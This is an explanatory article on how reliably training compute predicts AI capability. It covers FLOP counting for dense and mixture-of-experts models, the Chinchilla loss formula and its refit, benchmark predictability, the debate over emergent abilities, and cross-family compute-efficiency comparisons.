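# How reliably training compute predicts AI capability across architectures

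## What are training compute and capability, and how is each measured?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the counts for large language models reach 10²⁴ or more. These models learn mostly during pretraining, which adjusts the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and reasons. "Compute" here means pretraining compute unless post-training is specifically mentioned.

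Forecasters and regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability, which is much harder to measure. A simple calculation gives a model's compute from its size and the amount of text used to train it, often before the model exists. How well compute stands in for capability depends on what else is held fixed and on how each is measured.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists mainly of large matrices of numbers, its parameters or weights. To process a token, the computer multiplies a list of numbers representing that token by one matrix after another. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through N parameters costs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which finds how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because at every layer the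 computer needs the effect on the layer's weights and also the effect on its inputs. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the estimate this way. The estimate is good for ordinary models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

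The largest omission from 6ND is attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard design) compares each token with the tokens before it. 6ND leaves out these comparisons because they involve no parameters, and the compute they require grows with the length of the text. In a transformer of standard proportions, attention increases compute by a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could drop the term.

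Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of the parameter count N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The choice makes little difference for large models, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that leaving embeddings out biases estimates for small models, and that this explains much of why the two teams found different scaling exponents.

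Recurrent transformers reuse their weights by sending each token through the same layers several times. With four passes, the training compute is about four times what 6ND gives for the stored parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that such models perform slightly better for their size but use more compute per parameter.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, follows the convention of defining compute as the number of operations needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes pilot experiments and abandoned runs.

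### Dense, sparse, recurrent and hybrid models

A dense transformer uses every parameter on every token, so 6ND applies without adjustment. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. In the standard layout, the feed-forward part holds about two-thirds of the layer's weights.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces most of its feed-forward parts with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count can therefore grow a lot while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, stays small. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) plots total parameters and forward operations per token for well-known models. The dense models lie along the line of two operations per parameter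 (2N), and the MoE models lie far below it.

State-space models and other linear recurrent models don't use attention. They keep a memory of fixed size and update it at each token, fading old contents and adding new ones. Processing the ten-thousandth token takes no more compute than the tenth, whereas with attention the total compute grows as the square of the text's length. Recall suffers because a memory of fixed size cannot keep a long text word for word. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer has to store 512 mebibytes, while one of the paper's recurrent layers stores about one mebibyte.

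Hybrid models stack attention layers and recurrent layers. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The attention layers are meant to supply the recall that the recurrent layers lack. Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 are other recent hybrids.

### DeepSeek-V3, counted several ways

The MoE case is where 6ND goes badly wrong in careless hands, since N could mean two very different numbers. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because its makers published so much about it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active on each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Nearly every layer has 256 experts to choose from, of which eight work on a given token, plus one that always works. With the active parameters,

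C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the same calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high because most of the experts are inactive for any given token.

The company's engineers have also published their own count of operations per token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, assume texts of 4,096 tokens and compare two MoE models with two dense ones:

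| Model | Active parameters | 6N, billion FLOP per token | Zhao and colleagues, billion FLOP per token | Difference from 6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (MoE) | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

For DeepSeek-V3, the gap is 28 billion operations per token, and attention is enough to explain it. A token in a 4,096-token text has about 2,048 tokens before it on average. Multiplying that number by the 61 layers and the attention sizes in the technical report gives about 31 billion operations per token for attention.

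At a context of 128,000 tokens, the same sum comes to nearly 1,000 billion, more than four times the 6N part. DeepSeek trained the model briefly at such lengths, in two extra stages after the main run. Judging by the batch sizes in the report, those stages covered less than 1% as many tokens as the main run but took over 4% as many chip-hours. Longer attention probably explains much of the difference. 6ND would be a poor estimate of training compute for a model that did most of its training on long texts.

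Researchers can also estimate compute without knowing the architecture, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts this share at around 30–50% for large training runs. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800s. Over that time, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would require about 340 trillion per second on each chip. An H800 can do roughly 1,000 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit, and DeepSeek used a mixture, so 340 trillion is plausible. Counting all 671 billion parameters would require 6,200 trillion per second, about three times the chip's 8-bit peak.

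An informed estimate of training compute for a well-documented model is accurate to within perhaps 10 or 20%. If the developer publishes neither the model's size nor the amount of training data, the hardware method is the only option, and uncertainty about utilization alone makes that estimate uncertain by a factor of almost two.

### Loss, and the Chinchilla formula

Loss is the outcome most closely tied to training. For each token in a text it has not seen, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 1.97, measured with natural logarithms, corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.97 ≈ 7.2, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens.

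Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text, so comparing model families requires a unit such as bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. The models must also be tested on the same text.

Loss is also where the best-known formula comes in. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 dense transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their final losses with

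L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, however much compute was used, because the words so far do not fully determine the next one. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the parameter count N grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens and for a limited number of steps. The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

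The original paper gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but these values were off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as members of the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding in the printed exponents added to the error. The old values imply that the best use of compute at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the model sizes in the original paper are ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever interpretation is used.

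With the refitted values, Chinchilla's own N and D give a loss of about 1.97 (1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, with each term rounded). Nearly all of this is the irreducible term, E = 1.82. More compute reduces only the small remainder, L − E, often called the reducible loss.

Compute appears nowhere in the formula. It enters when one asks for the lowest loss at a fixed C = 6ND. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), roughly the square root of compute, the best D likewise, and the reducible loss falls as

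L − E = K / C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.18,

where K is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps the two relations apart, as one should: L(C) follows only the best loss at each level of compute, while L(N, D) covers every combination of size and data.

Most real models do not lie on the L(C) curve. GPT-3 and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Recent developers deliberately exceed that ratio because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. Two models with the same architecture and the same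 C can therefore differ in loss because their developers split the compute differently between parameters and tokens.

### Benchmarks and capability indices

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write a working program or answer a chemistry question. The usual measure of these abilities is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score from 0 to 100%.

A model with a worse loss can still score higher on a benchmark. In DeepSeek's own tests, before post-training, DeepSeek-V3 had a slightly worse loss than Llama 3.1 405B on a standard collection of English text (0.548 bits per byte against 0.542), but it scored 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which may explain much of the difference.

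A benchmark distinguishes between models only in the middle of its score range. Weak models score at the floor, which is 25% for guessing on four-option questions, and strong models score near the ceiling. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress over a long period.

A capability index is a way round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using a method that comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams have to be compared. The continuing version is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the model behind it, which in letters that do not clash with those above is

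expected score = σ(s × (θ − d)),

where θ is the capability of the AI model, d the difficulty of the benchmark, s the steepness with which its scores rise, and σ the S-shaped logistic function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting program finds all the θ, d and s together from the table of scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On one steep benchmark, ARC-AGI, a model climbs from 20% to 80% within about 13 points of the index. On the shallower WeirdML the same climb takes about 35.

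The fit does not use compute data, so if the index rises with compute, that is a finding about AI models and not an artefact of how the index was built.

How well a single number can summarize a model's capability is debatable. In Epoch AI's data, the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averages 0.73, so a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on a test with images, while several Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image test. Equal steps on the index also may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The order of models on the index is therefore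 safer to use than the distances between them.

### Comparing methods in units of compute

When a new training method beats an old one, the difference in loss or index points is hard to interpret. The compute-equivalent gain, which Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes it easier to interpret by translating it into compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third of the compute.

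Gopher took about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by the 6ND estimate, and the refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for its size and data. A model with Chinchilla's balance of size and data would reach the same loss with about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the formula is right, better balance alone would roughly halve the compute needed at that scale.

The qualifier "at that scale" is needed because f may change with C. Suppose compute is plotted on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales, so that each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. A power law such as K/C^γ is then a straight line sloping down to the right. The new method's line is below the old method's, and the gain is how far left the new line is from the old one at the same loss.

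If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same everywhere, so f is a constant. This is an offset change. Someone who measures f on small models can apply the result to large ones.

In a slope change, the new line is steeper, so the distance between the lines grows towards the right. If the old method has exponent γ and the new one γ′, the gain f grows in proportion to C^(1 − γ/γ′). With made-up values of γ = 0.15 and γ′ = 0.18, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5, so a gain of 2 in a small experiment would become about 14 in a run 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found a widening gap of this sort between transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

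The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. The lines are straight only after subtracting the right value of E, the irreducible loss, and the two published fits of the Chinchilla data give values of E that differ by 0.12, almost as much as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. A wrong E bends both lines, and over a short range a bend looks much like a difference in slope.

In these terms, the statement that compute predicts capability contains three claims. The narrowest is that small training runs predict the results of large ones when both use the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, data mix, optimizer and schedule. This claim concerns only one line on the plot and does not involve f.

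A broader claim is that compute predicts capability across different recipes in use at the same time, such as a dense model and an MoE model from the same year with equal compute. Each recipe has its own line relating compute to capability, and compute predicts capability well across recipes only to the extent that these lines are close together.

The claim that compute predicts capability across years is broader still. Training methods improve, so 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model today than it did in 2022. Compute can therefore predict capability across years only if we know when the model was trained and someone has measured how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

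## How well does compute predict loss and benchmark scores when the recipe stays the same?

With a fixed recipe, compute predicts loss very well. The best-known demonstration is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained a series of smaller models by the same methods, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their final losses with

L(C) = aC^b + c.

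The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. It reports that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", but it published a graph and no error figure. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the models on that graph span about ten orders of magnitude of compute.

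Over such distances the constant c, the irreducible loss, matters a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues left it out and fitted loss as a pure power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* finds that nearly every published fit without an irreducible term gives the same value. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the total loss by about 11%, which can't continue indefinitely. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced run with 1/10,000 of Chinchilla's compute would have a loss of about 2.63. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, extended from that point, predicts a loss of 1.66 at Chinchilla's compute, which is below the formula's irreducible loss of 1.82.

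*Skaling* (2026) reports that leading labs project their large runs almost entirely with laws of this kind, whose only input is compute. This works because the labs hold the ratio of training tokens to parameters roughly constant. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) varied this ratio from 5 to 640 across 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three public text collections. On a logarithmic plot of reducible loss against compute, each ratio gave its own straight line, and the lines were nearly parallel. Training a small model on extra text is therefore an offset change, because it wastes about the same fraction of the compute at every scale.

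The team then used five small models to predict the loss of two larger ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Each larger model took roughly 300 times as much compute as the five small models together. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss.

An error of 0.7% is larger than it sounds, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Lowering the 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.7% would take over a quarter more compute, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. The forecast was still good, given that it came from runs 300 times smaller. The method did less well at the edges of the data. Models with only five tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and loss on program code was often hard to predict for models trained only on filtered English web text.

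### From loss to benchmark scores

To get from loss to scores, Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve,

average error = ε − k·e^(−gL),

where the error is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 benchmarks, and ε, k and g are constants. Chaining the two curves gives a score for any amount of compute. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama collection, the predicted average error was within 0.05% of the true value, from models that used a twentieth of the compute. On the other two collections the prediction was off by 0.14% and 2.9%.

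Single benchmarks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a short text, the predicted error rate was off by 26% for RedPajama and by about 80% for the other two collections. Averaging across benchmarks presumably helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. The 0.05% figure was probably also partly luck, since it rose to 10.6% when the team left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

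Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined these models' results on all 46 benchmarks that Gadre and colleagues had used. They counted a benchmark as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) qualified. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

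The 39% depends partly on the judgement of Lourie and colleagues, who give no numerical cut-off for a close fit. The models were also small. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 benchmarks because at least one of their models with about 150 million parameters beat chance by ten points, and the other 29 did not meet that condition. At least 11 of the 28 irregular benchmarks must come from those 29, and some of them may simply have been too hard for models of this size. The 39% applies to a common kind of small-scale experiment and does not measure the share of abilities that are unpredictable in frontier models.

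The trend also changes easily with the set-up, which is harder to explain away. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as scale increased in Gadre and colleagues' data, but followed a clean trend in a separate set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both teams trained on some of the same text collections, but they differed in details of the architecture, the wording of the questions and the number of example questions shown to the model. Gadre and colleagues' version of the test also offered fewer answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the Allen Institute's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range for one to be visible.

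The choice of text for measuring loss can also change how models compare, even though Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed in 2024 that losses on different datasets can predict one another. Lourie and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss on web text, those trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than those trained on C4, a collection of web pages. The C4 models scored higher when the comparison used loss on program code instead.

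A more favourable result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the law on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On larger runs, its predictions were off by two percentage points on average across 12 benchmarks. The direct law had a relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step versions, which predict loss first and then use it to predict accuracy. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse, because a small error in the predicted loss grows when the second curve converts it into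 accuracy.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. The Apple team extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 at most, used well-behaved benchmarks, and left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. They also kept one data mix, and found that models trained only on C4 scored at chance on code and mathematics. Even changing the proportions of the data can move the curve. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on different mixes of the same text sources. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning tasks.

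### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the correlation with compute remains after each step in the calculation from loss to accuracy.

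The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right answer, which is its loss with the sign reversed. Taking the exponential gives the answer's probability among everything the model could have written. Dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share among them. The model scores 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

Some made-up numbers for a question with four options show how a better model can score worse:

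| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.006, 0.003, 0.001 | 0.024, 0.004, 0.002 |
| Right answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is lower. But it gives one wrong answer four times the probability, so it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Larger training runs tend to raise the probability of right and wrong options together, presumably because a better model gives more probability to all plausible answers. For any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

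To measure the effect, they computed the correlation between compute and score for each question in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, across the models and saved checkpoints within each of five model families. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong cut it further. The proportion declined similarly on the other benchmarks.

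Averaging over more questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the errors aren't random noise around a smooth trend. A shift of probability between wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible but have not done it.

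OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, was an easier case because the problems have no wrong options to choose from. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports very accurate predictions for one group and nearly as good ones for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't forecast results on problems that small models never solve.

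### Abilities that appear suddenly

Those problems are central to a dispute over whether some abilities can be predicted at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then jumped. Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times as much compute.

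Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at their largest sizes, around 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The GPT-3 team suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But PaLM, a Google model of the same general type, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that such jumps may result from how performance is measured. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. This rises to 11% at 0.8 per token, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95, so steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden leap in the score. A small test makes the leap look even sharper, because a model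 with a true score of 0.1% will usually get nothing right on 100 questions.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, finding on six of their tasks that loss on the right answers improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. They still considered the explanation incomplete, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option, not write a long answer. The work on wrong options partly supports them, since Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the Brier score, a smooth alternative to accuracy, was hardly more closely linked to compute than the right answer's share was.

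Other explanations suit multiple-choice tests better. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and then rose steadily. At first these trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once scores on easy questions began to rise again. Someone who tracks the groups separately can predict this rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks improves only once pretraining loss falls below a certain level. If so, a forecaster who knows the level can work out how much compute it takes to reach it, but can't find the level from small models whose loss is still above it.

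Chance may also affect whether scores improve steadily or jump as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained with the same data and settings but different random starting values. Some series of increasingly large models improved steadily, while others jumped. On some tasks the results fell into separate clusters, so a series with one model at each size can show a jump just because one model landed in the lower cluster and the next in the upper one. The evidence comes from toy models and from language models with some of their weights reset, because training many large models from scratch would cost too much.

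The measurement explanation is convincing for long answers marked all-or-nothing, where it gives forecasters a smoother trend to extrapolate. The jump still matters, since a program that is 90% correct may be useless. The dispute is less settled for multiple-choice tests. Sometimes even the direction of a trend is unreliable. Larger models had been doing worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline.

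### Predicting from token-level losses and past scores

Average loss weights every token equally, although predicting a step in a calculation probably reveals more about mathematical ability than predicting a comma. Ge and colleagues therefore learned a weight for each token in a small set of test texts and used the weighted loss to predict scores on six benchmarks. The predictions had a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points.

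*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. It was trained on records from 144 training runs, which covered models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. NeuNeu predicts the rest of a new run's benchmark scores from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve from loss to accuracy. NeuNeu's error was 44% lower even though the logistic curve used the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

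A version of NeuNeu that used only past scores achieved about 90% of the reduction, so the token probabilities contributed roughly 0.16 of a percentage point. Giving the network the average loss instead of the token probabilities was no better than giving it no loss at all.

NeuNeu needs the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so it can't solve the problem OpenAI faced with GPT-4, which was to predict a model's score before training starts. It is more useful for deciding which of two runs to continue. It picked the run that ended up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. The logistic curve was least accurate on unfamiliar recipes. Its error on the Pythia models and Olmo Hybrid, which differ from the 144 runs in data, size and architecture, was around four times as high as on new runs of a familiar recipe.

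## How well does compute predict scores across many model families?

Compute predicts scores much less reliably when models come from different families. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge where random guessing scores 25% on average. Llama-2 7B, which Meta released a year later, scores 44% with less than a quarter of the training compute.

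In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected these figures and the same ones for dozens of other models to see whether the differences between families follow a pattern. They concluded that all families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

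### From benchmark scores to shared capabilities

The team used 77 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The team estimated training compute as 6ND, where N is the published number of parameters and D is the published number of training tokens.

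Three equations make up the method. The first relates a model's scores to its capabilities:

B_i ≈ g_i · S

B_i is the model's score on benchmark i. S is a short list of numbers, one for each capability, and g_i lists benchmark i's weight for each capability. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of S and g_i and adding the results.

The capabilities are derived from the eight benchmark scores by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers per model can nearly reproduce all eight scores. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third emphasizes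 mainly programming.

The second equation brings in compute:

S ≈ p_f log C + q_f

Each family f has its own slope p_f and intercept q_f. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for over 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9). The other two components generally behaved the same way. However, a high R² is easy to get with so few models. Llama-2 has three and Llama-3 has two, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

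The third equation predicts the score Y on some other, usually harder, task:

σ⁻¹(Y) ≈ u · S + v

Here σ⁻¹, the inverse of the logistic function, turns a score between 0 and 1 into log-odds. The weights u and the constant v have no subscript f because they are the same for every family. Two models with equal capabilities should therefore do equally well on the task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

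To test this, the team fitted the equation to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the results of the other 30. It worked well on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, the team made the test harder by fitting only models below a quarter of that compute, and the predictions were still accurate. Compute alone gave much worse predictions and fitted even the smaller models poorly. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted those models' results well.

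These successes are evidence that benchmark scores predict other scores across families. They are weaker evidence that compute does, because it enters only through the second equation. To use that equation on a new family, a forecaster must already have tested at least two of its models to estimate the family's slope and intercept.

### Turning an efficiency gap into compute

When two families have the same slope, the gap between their intercepts converts into a compute multiple. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that capability rises by 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute in both families, and that family A's intercept is 0.6 higher than family B's. To match family A, family B needs 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 more orders of magnitude of compute, or 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as much. That multiple is the same at every scale, so it is an offset change.

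Ruan and colleagues generalize this by calculating how much compute a model from a reference family, Llama-2, would need to match any other model. The calculation is easiest to follow on a single benchmark, such as HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations. Llama-2 7B scores 77.7% and Llama-2 70B scores 87.3%, which are 1.25 and 1.93 in log-odds. The larger model took ten times the compute, so the slope is 0.68 per tenfold increase. BLOOM scores 76.4%, or 1.18 in log-odds, which is 0.075 below Llama-2 7B. Dividing by the slope gives 0.11 of a tenfold step in compute. A Llama-2 model would therefore match BLOOM with 10^−0.11 ≈ 0.78 times the compute of Llama-2 7B, or 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is a sixth of what BLOOM took.

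The same calculation gives the following multiples for some other models in the data. A multiple of 2 means that Llama-2 would need twice as much compute as the other model to reach the same score.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple on MMLU | Multiple on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 72 | 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | score at chance | 1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.4 | 0.6 |
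| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The multiples are rough because each Llama-2 line is drawn through only two models, and some of the comparisons extend it well below the smaller one. But the differences between the two columns are too large to be explained by this. Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, looks more efficient than Llama-2 on MMLU and less efficient on HellaSwag. Pythia 12B can't answer MMLU questions at all, but its HellaSwag score is almost exactly what the Llama-2 line predicts for its compute.

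Ruan and colleagues' equations allow for this, because p_f and q_f are lists with a separate entry for each capability. A family can be efficient at gaining one capability and inefficient at gaining another, so its compute multiple depends on the test. The multiple can also depend on scale. On MMLU, Qwen1.5's multiple is about 8 for the 0.5B model, 2.4 for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 72B model. If those numbers are right, Qwen1.5 and Llama-2 differ in slope as well as offset.

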